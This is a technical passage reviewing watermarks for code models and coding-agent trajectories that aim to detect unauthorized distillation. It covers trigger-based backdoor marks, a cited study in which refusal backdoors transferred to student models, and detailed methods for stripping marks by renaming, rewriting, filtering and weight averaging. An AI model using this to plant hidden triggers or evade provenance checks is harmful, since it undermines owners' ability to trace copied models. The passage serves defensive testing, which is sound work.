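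A trigger chosen to work on the original model may fail on a copy. Searching for a trigger that also works on a simulated copy, called a shadow model, makes it more likely to work on a real copy. When Yang and colleagues left out the shadow model, the `list()` mark no longer showed up in a copied model (p = 0.15), although the `flush=False` mark did.

Training two full models at once takes a lot of memory, so Yang and colleagues keep one shared base model fixed and train a small set of extra weights, called a LoRA adapter, for each model. For CodeGen-350M, this reduces the number of trained weights to about 1.5% of what two full models would need.

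To test a suspect model, the verifier has it continue 100 unfinished programs, once with the trigger and once without. The verifier then compares the two sets of answers with a t-test, which checks whether two averages differ by more than chance would explain. A p-value below 0.01 counts as a positive result. Because both sets come from the same model, the verifier does not have to guess how often an unmarked model would write `list()`. Before any attack, the marked CodeGen model wrote `list()` in 84 answers with the trigger and 15 without it. Marking the models lowered pass@1 by 0.1 to 3.3 percentage points.

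### Three watermarks, three kinds of training

Yang and colleagues tested CodeGen-350M and DeepSeek-Coder-1B, which has about 1.3 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on 200,000 Python functions from CodeSearchNet, which stood in for a company's private data, and then marked it. The attacker had another 100,000 functions from the same collection. In the main attack, logit-based distillation, the student was trained for five passes over these functions to match the marked model's next-token scores. Each student had the same architecture as its teacher and started from the same public weights.

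The two rival watermarks, CodeMark and ToSyn, needed adapting for the retest. CodeMark, which was built for datasets, uses one substitution as the trigger for another. In the retest, `list()` was the trigger for `range(0, x)`, and `foo.__call__()`, an unusual way to write `foo()`, was the trigger for the other three marks. ToSyn has no trigger, so the test compared marked output with unmarked output.

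With four substitutions and two models, there were eight tests for each watermark.

| Watermark | Before copying | After logit-based distillation | After further fine-tuning on clean code | After token-based distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToSyn | 8 of 8 positive, p from $10^{-39}$ to $10^{-68}$ | 8 of 8 positive, p from $10^{-12}$ to $10^{-44}$ | Mark soon vanishes | No result published |
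| CodeMark | 8 of 8 positive, p from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-26}$ | 0 of 8 positive | Not tested | No result published |
| CodeGenGuard | 8 of 8 positive, p from $10^{-15}$ to $10^{-32}$ | 8 of 8 positive, p from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-33}$ | Mark lasts longer than ToSyn's | Negative in all cases |

For the fourth column, the attacker trained the copies for up to three more passes on the same 100,000 functions, this time learning from the human-written code itself. Yang and colleagues did not train the CodeMark copies further, because logit-based distillation had already removed the mark. In four of the eight CodeMark tests, the trigger did not raise the rate of the marked form. Three others had p-values between 0.03 and 0.07, so a larger test might have found a faint trace.

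In token-based distillation, the attacker cut off the 100,000 functions at random points, had the marked model complete them, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the public model on the results. The students came close to their teachers in quality, with BLEU scores of 21.44 against 21.69 for CodeGen and 22.20 against 23.28 for DeepSeek, but neither student carried CodeGenGuard's mark.

One published p-value for CodeGenGuard is probably wrong. The main results give $7 \times 10^{-13}$ for `list()` in the CodeGen copy after logit-based distillation. But Yang and colleagues also report that this copy wrote `list()` 51 times with the trigger and 16 times without, which corresponds to $7 \times 10^{-8}$, the value given in another of their tables. Both values are far below the threshold.

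### How much of the mark the copies inherited

A p-value is a poor measure of inheritance because it also depends on the number of answers. When Yang and colleagues increased the number of test prompts for CodeGenGuard from 25 to 1,000, the share of marked answers hardly changed, but the p-value fell to around $10^{-300}$.

For ToSyn, the more useful figure is how many of the student's answers contain each marked form, which can be calculated from the published results. The paper lists how often each form appears in unmarked and marked output. Each test compares two sets of 100 answers, and the p-values match Welch's t-test. If the controls were those same unmarked answers, only one student rate fits each p-value. The student columns below give these rates, in answers out of 100.

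| Marked form | CodeGen, unmarked | CodeGen, marked | CodeGen student | DeepSeek, unmarked | DeepSeek, marked | DeepSeek student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `flush=False` | 0 | 84 | 60 | 0 | 93 | 76 |
| `range(0, x)` | 5 | 91 | 78 | 3 | 93 | 85 |
| `list()` | 14 | 95 | 60 | 14 | 91 | 82 |
| `dict()` | 17 | 98 | 69 | 18 | 97 | 87 |

The marked columns fall short of 100 because some answers contained neither form. Retention, the share of the mark that a student inherits, is

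$$R = \frac{p_{\text{student}} - p_{\text{unmarked}}}{p_{\text{marked}} - p_{\text{unmarked}}}.$$

Retention ranges from 57% for `list()` in CodeGen to 91% for `range(0, x)` in DeepSeek. Each student rate has a sampling error of about four or five points, so small differences between substitutions mean little. The DeepSeek students retained more in all four cases. Size may explain this, but the researchers also trained all of CodeGen's weights and only an adapter for DeepSeek.

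Imperfect retention makes a diluted mark harder to find. When only a tenth of the relevant examples carry the mark, the expected rate drops from 23% to 19.5% if training only on marked code gives a rate of 60% rather than 95%. The verifier then needs about 1,800 opportunities from the suspect and as many from the controls, instead of 620 from each.

### Why one mark washes out and the other never arrives

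A small calculation accounts for most of the pattern. Take a place in a program where only `[]` and `list()` are possible. Let $s$ be the difference between the student's scores for the two forms, and let $q = 1/(1+e^{-s})$ be its probability of writing `list()`. If the training text uses `list()` in a share $r$ of such places, the average loss and its slope are

$$L = -r \ln q - (1-r)\ln(1-q), \qquad \frac{dL}{ds} = q - r.$$

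Training moves $s$ against the slope, so each example changes the student in proportion to the gap between the text's habit and its own.

A student that starts out using `list()` for 15% of empty lists and trains on answers that always use it has a gap of 85 points, and it learns quickly. Suppose it reaches 60% and its makers then fine-tune it on ordinary code, where `list()` appears 15% of the time. The gap is now 45 points in the other direction, so the same training process that added the mark removes it by moving the student back toward 15%.

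With CodeGenGuard, a customer who never sends the trigger gets `list()` at about the ordinary rate, so a student model trained on these answers learns nothing about the mark. The mark's dependence on the trigger also protects it once it is inside a model. Clean code contains no triggers, so fine-tuning on it does not directly correct the model's response to a trigger and can weaken the mark only as a side effect of other changes to the weights.

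Logit-based distillation can transfer the hidden behaviour because the student also learns from the teacher's scores for tokens that the teacher does not write. Yang and colleagues compared the marked models with clean ones on prompts without the trigger. The most probable next token was the same in 81% to 93% of cases, but the full distributions differed measurably. They suggest that the student learns the mark from these differences, some of which may come from the marked models' extra training.

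A separate experiment with a different kind of backdoor produced the same split. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen and Gemma models to refuse any request that contained a trigger. These teachers refused almost every triggered request. The researchers then trained students on 3,000 examples from each teacher, none of which showed the backdoor at work. Students trained on written output refused 1.7% of triggered requests on average, slightly less than the untouched models' 2.2%. Students trained on the teachers' scores refused 20.5% on average and 85.5% in the most extreme case.

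The choice of trigger mattered a lot. One trigger combined words common in the training prompts, such as "name", "difference" and "many". When the student learned from the teacher's scores on ordinary questions, this trigger made the larger Qwen student refuse 69% of requests, compared with 16.5% for the made-up word "BadMagic". Common words give the student more chances to learn parts of the association between the trigger and refusing. CodeMark's trigger `foo.__call__()` is rare in ordinary Python, which may be why its marks did so badly.

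Mansurov and colleagues also fine-tuned teachers on the questions of a difficult science test, which changed their output in general rather than only after a trigger. This effect passed to students through written answers, raising their average test result from 26.3% to 31.1%, the same gain as when students learned from the teachers' scores. Most of these experiments used a single training run, and none involved code, but they support the explanation that written answers transmit a teacher's general habits much better than its hidden ones.

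### What an API owner can take from the comparison

CodeGenGuard did well in the comparison overall, but mainly against attackers who can see next-token scores, which few API customers can. Mansurov and colleagues gave their student models the teacher's top 1,000 scores at every position. When the students learned only from the teacher's written answers, which is the normal case, CodeGenGuard failed every time. The paper acknowledges this weakness.

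Yang and colleagues argue that token-based copying is too slow to be attractive. For CodeGen-350M on one consumer graphics card, generating the answers took about six hours and training on them took another two, while logit-based distillation took about four in total. They point out that an attacker might as well fine-tune the public model directly on the original dataset, which took about six hours and gave a better BLEU score of 22.28.

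This argument depends on the dataset that stood in for private data, which meant the attacker in the experiment already had similar functions written by people. A company that copies a leading commercial model wants abilities it has no such dataset for. It also does not need to run the teacher itself, because it can use the API, and the campaigns Anthropic reported show that some companies will pay for millions of answers.

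ToSyn is closer to what an API owner needs, but Yang and colleagues publish no test of it after token-based distillation, the attack it was designed for. The original study succeeded with older models, and Zhao and colleagues detected green lists learned from coding answers, but neither result shows how well a substitution mark in a current code model would survive token-based distillation followed by further training.

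It is also unclear what the ToSyn students in the retest learned from, because Yang and colleagues do not explain how they trained them. ToSyn edits the text only after the model has finished, so the next-token scores used in logit-based distillation carry no mark, yet the students still picked one up. Yang and colleagues may have first trained a teacher to write marked code, in which case they tested a version of ToSyn whose mark is in the weights. Their conference slides fit this reading, since they depict the unconditional mark as the usual behavior of a marked model. Alternatively, they may have trained the students on marked text, which would make the experiment closer to token-based distillation and the result more encouraging for an API owner.

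The retest also made ToSyn's mark as strong as possible by converting every suitable place. Li and colleagues describe a "stealthily tweaked distribution" among synonyms, which suggests that some places keep their usual form. Converting only half of the places would roughly halve the excess a student could inherit, and the verifier would need about four times as many answers to detect it. The full conversion therefore probably favoured ToSyn in the first stage. However, the retest evaluated each substitution alone, while an owner who uses several can combine the evidence.

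The finding that ToSyn's mark "vanishes" also depends on the size of the test. With 100 answers on each side and a natural rate of 14%, a student that writes `list()` 28 times, twice the natural rate, would get a p-value of about 0.015, which is too high to count as a detection. For `flush=False`, which unmarked models never wrote, six uses in 100 would not be enough to detect the mark. A test with 1,000 answers could detect much smaller traces of the mark, if they exceeded the natural variation between code models.

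Further training may not always be as destructive as it was here. The attacker used Python functions from the same collection as before, so the data probably contained many examples of the choices that carried the marks. Other kinds of training would correct those choices less often. *Radioactive Feedback* (2026) describes a mark that a student acquires from another model's judgements of its answers rather than from that model's text. Ordinary fine-tuning weakened marks in the form of an answer but did not erase them. A mark in the choice of solution strategy remained essentially unchanged after 1,024 training steps, and reinforcement learning without the mark left even the marks in form close to their initial strength. For code, this suggests that a preference between two algorithms might outlast one between `[]` and `list()`, but it would be much harder to guarantee that programs using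 the two algorithms behave the same.

### Students from another family

In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the teacher and the student start from the same weights. A competitor copying a commercial model has no access to its weights and will usually build on a different base. This difference could affect whether a mark survives distillation, especially one that a reader cannot see in the text.

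In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a teacher's trait from apparently unrelated output. In the best-known experiment, a teacher prompted to love owls writes lists of numbers, and a student trained on those lists also comes to prefer owls. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that this works mainly when the two models start from the same weights, but *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that neither shared starting weights nor a shared architecture is necessary. The second study used base models rather than chat models, which may explain some of the disagreement. Until this is settled, a test on students that share the teacher's base model may make a hidden mark look stronger than it would be in practice. A substitution such as `list()` is visible in the text, so any student that learns to write code from it can learn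 the mark too.

A student smaller than its teacher may also inherit less of the mark. With the common-word trigger and the teacher's scores on ordinary questions, Mansurov and colleagues' refusal backdoor reached 69% in the Qwen student of the teacher's size but 19% in one about a third as large. For Gemma, the figures were 85.5% and 56.5%. *MarkTune* (2025) reports that detection of a watermark trained into a 7-billion-parameter Llama model fell only from 98.2% to 91.6% after logit-based distillation into a student of the same design. The paper notes that a smaller student could weaken or strengthen the signal.

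The evidence that marks transfer between models of different designs is better for prose. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) describes a watermark for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many specialised sub-networks. The researchers had two marked models continue 40,000 passages of web text, then trained a student on each model's output. The students were ordinary Llama models, which have no such sub-networks. The detector flagged 79% and 81% of the students' texts, compared with 1.4% and 1.3% of texts from control students trained on the output of unmarked versions of the same teachers.

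### A protocol for testing a code watermark

*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) sets out four conditions for an API watermark. The student $S_m$ is trained on marked answers and the student $S_c$ on unmarked ones, while $T_m$ and $T$ are the teacher with and without the mark. $V$ equals 1 when the test is positive, and $A$ is accuracy on the task.

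$$\Pr[V(S_m) = 1] \geq 1 - \epsilon \qquad \Pr[V(S_c) = 1] \leq \epsilon$$

$$A(S_c) - A(S_m) \leq \epsilon \qquad A(T) - A(T_m) \leq \epsilon$$

The test must detect marked students without flagging unmarked ones, and the mark must not noticeably lower the quality of either the student or the API. An owner should set a separate limit for each condition, because missing one copied model in ten may be tolerable, but wrongly accusing one innocent company in ten is not. The conditions also don't cover what happens to the student after distillation, which is where ToSyn had problems.

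A test for code can cover these points by training students under a range of conditions:

| Condition | Settings to compare | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Student model | The teacher's own base, another family, and a much smaller model | Whether the mark depends on a shared starting point or on size |
| Marked share of the relevant examples | 100%, 25%, 10%, 5%, 1% and 0% | How far an attacker can dilute the mark before the test fails |
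| Training method | All weights, and adapters of at least two sizes | Whether a light copy escapes detection |
| Later training | None, human-written code, general text, and reinforcement learning on coding tasks | How long the mark lasts, and which data remove it |

The training method should have its own row in the table because the model's owner cannot control it. When Chang and colleagues tested WM-Basin, detection rose from 16% to 100% as they enlarged the student's adapter.

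The experiment itself has six steps:

1. Choose tasks that the teacher can solve and the students cannot. For *TextSeal*, the researchers removed every problem that the student already answered correctly, so that the remaining answers had something to teach. Without this step, a student can do well on the final benchmark without having learned much from the teacher.
2. Collect the teacher's written answers and save each one before and after marking. For a substitution mark, the two versions then differ in nothing else.
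3. Train the students in pairs, one on each version, with the same prompts, order, settings and random seed. To dilute the mark, fill the rest of the training data with code from people and other models, as a real competitor would.
4. Put both students in each pair through the same later training. The researchers behind *Radioactive Feedback* continued their marked and clean models in lockstep in this way, so that any change common to both would not count as a change in the mark.
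5. At each stage, ask both students to complete the same unseen prompts. Record the rate of each marked form and the number of answers as well as the p-value, and calculate the retention.
6. At the same stages, measure pass@1 for both students and for the base model they started from.

The last step lets us compare how well the mark and the copied skill survive. Suppose a base model passes 30% of the tasks, the teacher 70% and the student 60%. The student has acquired three quarters of the teacher's advantage. If later training removes the mark but also lowers the student to 35%, the attacker has lost most of the copied skill. If it removes the mark and the student still passes 60%, the mark has failed. Yang and colleagues report neither the starting models' BLEU scores nor the copies' quality after the final fine-tuning, so their results do not allow this comparison. For TextSeal, the students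 improved by 10% to 15% on school mathematics, and marking the answers did not significantly change the gain.

Testing three student models with six marked shares and five random seeds requires 90 training runs, not counting any later training of the students. Fine-tuning CodeGen-350M took Yang and colleagues about two hours, so 90 runs of that size would take about a week on one graphics card, but a student with several billion parameters would take far longer. An owner can save time by testing the smallest and largest marked shares first, and the others only if the results differ.

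Such a grid contains only 15 clean students, meaning students that saw no marked answers. If none of them tests positive, the rule of three for failure rates puts the false positive rate below 20%, which is too imprecise to support an accusation. The owner would need about 300 clean students, all testing negative, to show that the rate is below 1%. If the owner draws the substitutions at random from 220 possible sets, as in the decoy test, each clean student can be tested against every set. The resulting 3,300 trials are not independent, but they would expose a set that clean models often appear to follow.

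## Testing against an attacker who expects a watermark

A competitor who suspects a watermark can change the API's answers before training on them, and code is unusually easy to change. Formatters standardise spacing and line breaks, and many programmers run one every time they save a file. Editors can rename a variable throughout a project with one command, and refactoring tools replace clumsy constructions with tidier ones. If the program has unit tests, they quickly show whether the new version still works, whereas someone who paraphrases an essay has no comparable check.

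Li and colleagues nevertheless report that attackers who know all of ToSyn's schemes can hardly remove its marks without making the stolen model much less accurate. These attackers may know less than that suggests. Yang and colleagues, who modelled their own attacker on ToSyn's, reveal the categories of substitution but not the particular substitution in use. Withholding this detail protects very little because, as Yang and colleagues warn, an attacker can reverse all the common substitutions. Doing so should not harm the copied model, since most Python programs already use `[]`.

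### Simple edits to marked programs

*Is the Watermarking of LLM-Generated Code Robust?* (Suresh, Ugare and colleagues, 2024) measured how well two green-list watermarks, one with a changing list and one with a fixed list (Unigram), survive edits by someone who knows nothing about the watermark. Llama-7B and CodeLlama-7B generated watermarked Python functions for HumanEval. A single function of about 100 tokens was too short to test reliably, so the researchers pooled three at a time and counted a score above 3 as positive. A program then applied each kind of edit five times at random places. The table shows the share of watermarked samples that still tested positive.

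| Edit | Changing list, Llama | Changing list, CodeLlama | Fixed list, Llama | Fixed list, CodeLlama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 82% | 76% | 72% |
| Rename a variable | 57% | 70% | 20% | 25% |
| Insert a print statement | 58% | 61% | 32% | 26% |
| Insert dead code | 38% | 45% | 1% | 3% |
| Wrap a statement in error handling | 22% | 28% | 11% | 9% |
| Random mix | 34% | 35% | 14% | 12% |

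The fixed list did much worse, although its designers meant it to withstand editing. One likely reason is that a green variable name counts as green every time it appears, so a single renaming can remove many green tokens. Yet in the earlier experiment with coding answers, the fixed list left a much stronger mark in a student model. An owner therefore has to test both how well a list withstands editing and how strongly it marks a student model before choosing one.

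These detection rates are a better guide to individual files than to copied models. A student model learns from the bias that remains across the whole training set, and a good deal can remain even when the detection rate is low. If scores have a standard deviation of 1, a fall in detection from 79% to 22% means that the average score dropped from about 3.8 to 2.2, so more than half of it survived. For the fixed list with dead code, the same calculation gives a drop from 3.7 to 0.7. A wider spread of scores would imply larger losses.

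Most of the edits would also produce poor training data. A student model trained on programs full of dead code and stray print statements would write such programs itself. An extra print statement changes what a program does, and Suresh and colleagues report no unit tests of the edited code. Renaming is the most realistic of these edits for a competitor, but the experiment replaced names with random dictionary words, which would make the code harder to learn from.

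### Finding marked samples in a dataset

An attacker who can tell which samples carry a mark can delete them. *DeCoMa* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that does this for code datasets. It targets paired patterns such as CodeMark's, in which one substitution is the trigger for another.

DeCoMa looks for pairs of code patterns that occur together unusually often. It ignores differences in names and numbers, so it treats `print(total, flush=True)` and `print(name, flush=True)` as the same pattern. It also compares the dataset with a sample of unmarked code, to avoid flagging pairs that are also common there, such as `numpy` and `np`. The attacker can use DeCoMa without knowing what the watermark is or whether there is one.

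Xiao and colleagues tested DeCoMa on datasets for code completion, summarisation and search, using 14 kinds of mark drawn from two watermarks and two backdoor attacks that could serve as watermarks. DeCoMa found all the marked samples in every case. It still worked when only 0.1% of the samples carried a mark, and it took 17 minutes to check about 450,000 samples. The researchers estimated that a language model takes about 36 seconds to rewrite one 500-token sample, so rewriting the whole dataset one sample at a time would take more than six months.

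When DeCoMa deletes samples it suspects are watermarked, it also discards some unmarked ones. Xiao and colleagues call its false positive rate low and report that models trained on the remaining data performed almost as well as before. But *DuCodeMark* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeCoMa wrongly flagged more than a quarter of unmarked samples. The two studies share several authors, so the difference is probably not due to a faulty reproduction of DeCoMa. A competitor who has paid for each answer would notice a loss of that size.

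None of the 14 cases involved ToSyn or a green list, and nobody has yet tried DeCoMa on either kind of mark. DeCoMa relies on pairs, which an API watermark may not contain. For example, an API that always writes `list()` has no trigger to pair it with. If the owner uses several substitutions at once, they will often appear together, and DeCoMa might flag those combinations. But an attacker would hardly need DeCoMa, because a form that is several times more common than in other models' code is easy to notice on its own. Deleting marked samples would also be a poor choice against such an API, because the attacker would lose nearly every answer that creates an empty list. A green list is harder to find by counting, because it spreads its effect over thousands of small preferences.

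### Filtering a copied model's output

If a competitor offers the copied model only through an API, it can also try to remove the watermark from the code before sending it to customers. Yang and colleagues tested this on CodeGenGuard with Semgrep, a tool that searches code for patterns without running it. Their attacker knew the four categories of substitution and wrote general rules to find and delete any code that might contain the watermark.

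The rules were no better than guessing at telling marked code from unmarked code. For CodeGen, they flagged 62% of marked code and 64% of unmarked code, and for DeepSeek-Coder, 58% and 67%. They still deleted enough code that the verifier could then detect only two of the four marks in CodeGen and one of the four in DeepSeek-Coder. Pass@1 fell from 11.8% to 9.2% for CodeGen and from 39.5% to 24.5% for DeepSeek-Coder.

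Most of that damage probably comes from deleting code, which the attacker did not have to do. A function usually crashes without its line `names = list()`, but it works as before if the line is changed to `names = []`. The experiment therefore overstates what a careful attacker would lose. Yang and colleagues took this test from ToSyn's evaluation, which may help explain why Li and colleagues found removal so damaging. A filter of this kind is also useless once a competitor publishes the model's weights.

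In the same study, Yang and colleagues tried two attacks on the marked weights. Training a second watermark into the model weakened the first but left it detectable in all four tests. Averaging the weights of the marked CodeGen model with those of the public model it came from removed both of the marks tested. A competitor whose student started from a public model could try this too. The student would presumably also lose some of the copied skill, but Yang and colleagues do not report how well the averaged model programmed.

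### Hiding the mark in a style

DuCodeMark was a direct response to DeCoMa. Like the watermarks DeCoMa defeated, it marks a dataset, but it links a naming style to a pattern instead of linking two fixed patterns. C programmers usually write names such as `max_gap`. DuCodeMark changes the names in some C functions to the form `maxGap` and adds two line breaks to the text that those functions print. A model trained on the dataset learns to add the line breaks when a function's names follow the unusual style. Since the style covers thousands of names, no single pairing of a name with the line breaks is suspiciously frequent. Another version adds a variable's type to its name, as in `output_str`.

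DeCoMa found at most 57% of the marked samples, and models trained on what remained still tested positive. Chen and colleagues also divided ten computer science students into two groups and asked them to pick out suspicious code. The group that knew only that the code might carry a watermark picked 8% of the samples with the unusual name style and 14% of those marked by CodeMark. The group that also knew how the schemes worked picked 26% and 32%.

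Chen and colleagues also ran rewriting tools on 100 samples. The table shows how often each tool removed the mark.

| Tool | Unusual name style | Type in the name | Rewritten code that works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clang-format, a formatter | 0% | 0% | Not reported |
| Tigress and ProGuard, which scramble names and structure | 100% | 100% | Not reported |
| CodeLlama-7B | 94% | 90% | 5% to 6% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 96% | 62% to 64% |

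The last column gives what Chen and colleagues call the compilation rate, the share of rewritten code that kept basic syntactic and functional correctness. They argue that scrambled names make code nearly useless for training and that rewriting with a language model is too slow and unreliable. The first argument is plausible, although they did not train a model on scrambled code. But they did not test converting all names to the usual style, which would leave the names readable. Many companies' style checkers already require this.

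The second argument is weaker. GPT-4o took 925 seconds to rewrite 100 samples, so 100,000 would take about 11 days one at a time, but a company that sent 100 requests at once would finish in under three hours. It could also discard the programs that no longer worked. If 64% still worked, it would need to start with about 1.6 times as many answers to end up with the same number. Both rewriting models are now several generations old, and a current one should break fewer programs.

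Of the three defences discussed here, only DuCodeMark comes with a test of whether models inherit the mark, and the models in that test learned from a marked dataset rather than from an API's answers. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned three code models, each with 1 to 1.3 billion parameters, and found the mark in all of them for both C and Java. The mark was harder to detect when less of the data carried it. All four tests of DeepSeek-Coder on C were positive when half of the data was marked, but only one was positive when 20% was.

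DuCodeMark also makes a model less accurate if an attacker removes the marked samples from its training data. In some functions that return a decimal number, it replaces the result with `-1.0`. Marked functions of the same type, which return correct results, keep a model from learning this error. Without them, the faulty functions dominate and the model learns to return `-1.0`. In one experiment, removing the marked samples reduced pass@1 on functions that return a decimal number from 32.15% to 3.57%, but the benchmark contained only seven such functions.

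An API owner could not use this punishment, because it would send paying customers functions that return the wrong answer. Even the harmless-looking line breaks change what a program prints, which matters to a customer whose other software reads that output. Marking a style could still be useful if the owner found a pair of styles that did not change the program's behaviour.

### Keeping the mark out of the comments

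Lin, Xin and colleagues (2025) point out in *CODE ACROSTIC* that much of a code watermark may be in the comments or explanation a model adds to its program. A green list can influence far more word choices in the English than in the Python. Anyone collecting code for training is likely to drop the explanation, whether or not they are trying to remove a watermark.

Their scheme applies the green-list bias only after certain cue tokens. To choose the cues, they count pairs of neighbouring tokens in a large collection of text and select the tokens after which the next one is hardest to predict. The owner keeps the list of cues secret, and the detector counts only tokens that follow a cue. Unlike SWEET's detector, it does not have to run the code model. The published formula selects the most predictable positions instead, apparently because its inequality is reversed.

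The experiment used DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B on HumanEval. EWD is a variant of SWEET that gives uncertain tokens more weight instead of ignoring all the others.

| Watermark | Detected in the full answer | Detected in the code alone |
|---|---|---|
| Plain green list | 24.4% | 17.1% |
| SWEET | 87.2% | 16.5% |
| EWD | 87.2% | 20.7% |
| CODE ACROSTIC | 85.4% | 34.8% |

CODE ACROSTIC kept twice as large a share of its detection rate as SWEET did, but it still missed about two thirds of the programs. Its Pass@1 was 51.2%, below the unmarked model's 53.1%, while the other three watermarks raised Pass@1 slightly. Lin and colleagues did not test any other attack, such as renaming or rewriting.

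They also did not train a student model, but their result strengthens the suspicion that students trained on complete answers learn a green list mostly from the explanations. An owner should therefore train some students on the code alone and test only the code they write.

### Two marks in the same file

*MATRIX* (Nie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts two watermarks in each file, so the detector can still recognize the file as watermarked if only one is intact. The first is in the variable names, and may add a capital letter, an underscore or a suffix. The second is in the choice between equivalent constructions, such as a Python loop and its one-line form.

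MATRIX treats each place that it could change as a switch that is on or off. It sets the switches to satisfy secret equations, one of which might require that an even number of switches 1, 3 and 4 be on. Many settings satisfy the same equations, and MATRIX chooses among them at random, so an attacker who compares many marked files finds no fixed pattern. On Python benchmarks, it detected 99.2% of marked programs on average, and marking lowered the share of programs that passed their unit tests by at most 0.14 percentage points.

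Nie and colleagues attacked programs that carried both marks:

| Attack | Marked programs still detected |
|---|---|
| Random renaming of variables | 96% to 99% |
| Automatic refactoring | 92% to 98% |
| Reformatting | 97% to 100% |
| Rewriting by GPT-4o | 51% to 54% |

The high rates are unsurprising because renaming mainly damages one of the marks and refactoring the other. Only GPT-4o was likely to disturb both. Nie and colleagues do not report how often the detector finds a watermark in unmarked programs after GPT-4o rewrites them, so some of the 51% to 54% may be chance matches.

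They also assume that the attacker knows the general design but not the rules for changing code. They acknowledge that an attacker who knew the rules could "trivially strip the watermark". Their article lists the three naming rules, so anyone who uses MATRIX as published is relying on rules that are already partly public.

Nobody has tested whether a student model inherits this mark, and there is good reason to doubt it. A student might learn to write more names like `Factorial_val`, one of the published examples. But MATRIX randomly varies how it satisfies its equations from file to file, which hides the mark from an attacker and also leaves the student no obvious way to learn the equations.

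### What a fair test gives the attacker

Cryptographers judge a cipher on the assumption that the attacker knows everything about it except the key. A watermark for code should meet the same standard, because its method may leak through a former employee, a published paper or the marked answers themselves. The owner can appoint a separate team to play the attacker and divide the information like this:

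| | The attacking team gets | The owner withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Method | The software for marking and testing, and the full list of possible substitutions | The key, meaning the substitutions in use or the seed of the green list |
| Tools | Formatters, renaming and refactoring tools, a current rewriting model, unit tests, and code from other models | The unmarked originals of the API's answers, and any test that uses the real key |
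| Budget | Enough to rewrite every answer, replace the broken ones and train several students | Nothing, but the owner records what the team spends |

Keeping the key secret does little good if an attacker can remove the watermark without it. If an owner secretly uses three of 12 safe substitutions, as in the decoy test, an attacker who knows all 12 can restore the usual form everywhere without learning which three carried the mark. A green list has far too many possible keys to try them all, but an attacker can still weaken the mark by rewriting the code.

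The team should develop its attack on a practice version of the watermark, with a key of its own. It can mark another model's answers, train students on them and see which changes weaken the mark most efficiently. It then gets one attempt on answers marked with the real key. This resembles what a capable competitor could do, and the single attempt prevents the team from trying variations until one happens to beat the owner's test. If the owner then changes the watermark, the team has to start again, because an attack built for the old design is a weak test of the new one.

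The owner should judge the result on trained students, since a mark that vanishes from individual files may still be detectable in a model trained on thousands of them. At a minimum, the test needs four students:

| Training answers | Cleaned by the attacker | What the student shows |
|---|---|---|
| Marked | No | How strong the mark is without an attack |
| Marked | Yes | Whether the mark survives |
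| Unmarked | No | How well a student can learn the task |
| Unmarked | Yes | Whether cleaning causes false positives or damages the student |

Each student should receive the same further training, since a competitor can combine cleaning with further training. The attack succeeds if the student trained on cleaned, marked answers tests negative and still passes about as many programming tasks as the student trained on untouched, unmarked ones. The test report should give the p-value, the number of extra answers the attacker bought, the computing time used and the points of pass@1 lost. An attack that adds 5% to the cost of copying a model is a serious threat. Even one that doubles the cost may still be cheap for a company that would otherwise have to develop the same abilities itself.

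## Marking the output of coding agents and reasoning models

An API may return more than a finished program. A coding agent searches a project, reads and edits files, and runs tests until it can submit a patch, which is a list of changed lines. The record of these steps is called a trajectory, and a competitor can train on it as well as on code. Reasoning models also write out their thinking before they answer. A model's owner can mark the steps or the reasoning instead of the final code.

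An agent's choice of action also leaves more room for a watermark than the wording of a command does. Meng, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Watermarking LLM Agent Trajectories*, measured a code model's entropy over the records of an agent that solved mathematics problems by running Python. Entropy peaked at the start of each action and then fell. Running another calculation and giving the answer may both be plausible next steps, but once the model has begun a command, the rest is fairly predictable. The mark has to be in the actions rather than in the tools' output, because developers usually train agents only on what the model wrote.

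### Two ways to move a file

*On Protecting Agentic Systems' Intellectual Property via Watermarking* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with ToSyn, extends ToSyn's idea from code to tools. An agent can move a file by calling `MoveFile`, or by calling `CopyFile` and then `DeleteFile`. The paper's scheme, AgentWM, picks one form from each such group and multiplies its odds by $e^\delta$, as a green list does for tokens. If the agent would normally copy and delete 10% of the time and AgentWM picks that form, $\delta = 2$ raises the rate to 45%.

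The researchers used language models to find 101 groups of equivalent actions among 3,673 tools for data, business and social media. Some groups contain rival services, such as Outlook and Gmail for sending an email. In others, one option includes a harmless extra step, such as asking for a booking confirmation. Each customer gets a random selection of 5 to 20 groups, so the pattern in a copied model may also reveal which account supplied the training data.

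Wang and colleagues tested AgentWM on copies of Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The test almost perfectly separated 36 students trained on marked trajectories from 36 trained on clean ones, but the researchers chose its thresholds on those same models. Even if the test had flagged none of the 36 clean models, its true false positive rate could be as high as about 8%. The mark seems to do little harm to a student. A language model judged that an unmarked copy completed 65.2% of tasks, apparently the business ones, and that marked copies completed 63.7% to 66.4%. None of the three areas was programming.

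When the researchers hid the 12 guilty accounts for each area among 50,000 others, the best match was the right account 92% of the time for data, 94% for business and 81% for social media. These results assume that each student model learned from a single account, but Anthropic's February report described about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If each account had 12 of the 39 data groups active, a student trained on output from all of them would copy and delete about 21% of the time in the example above. That is well below the 45% the test looks for, and the student's overall pattern would not match any account.

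The paired actions are also not strictly equivalent. If a move is replaced by a copy and a deletion, and the deletion fails, the customer is left with two copies of the file. An email sent from Gmail comes from a different address than one sent from Outlook. The researchers tested the pairs in an environment where another language model supplied the tools' results, and two of them inspected 50 pairs by hand and found no faults. As described, the scheme also edits the record after the agent has acted, so the log may show a copy and a deletion when the agent moved the file. A customer who pays by the tool call or audits the log could reasonably object. Many coding agents run commands on the customer's computer, where the model's owner would have to make the substitution before the command runs.

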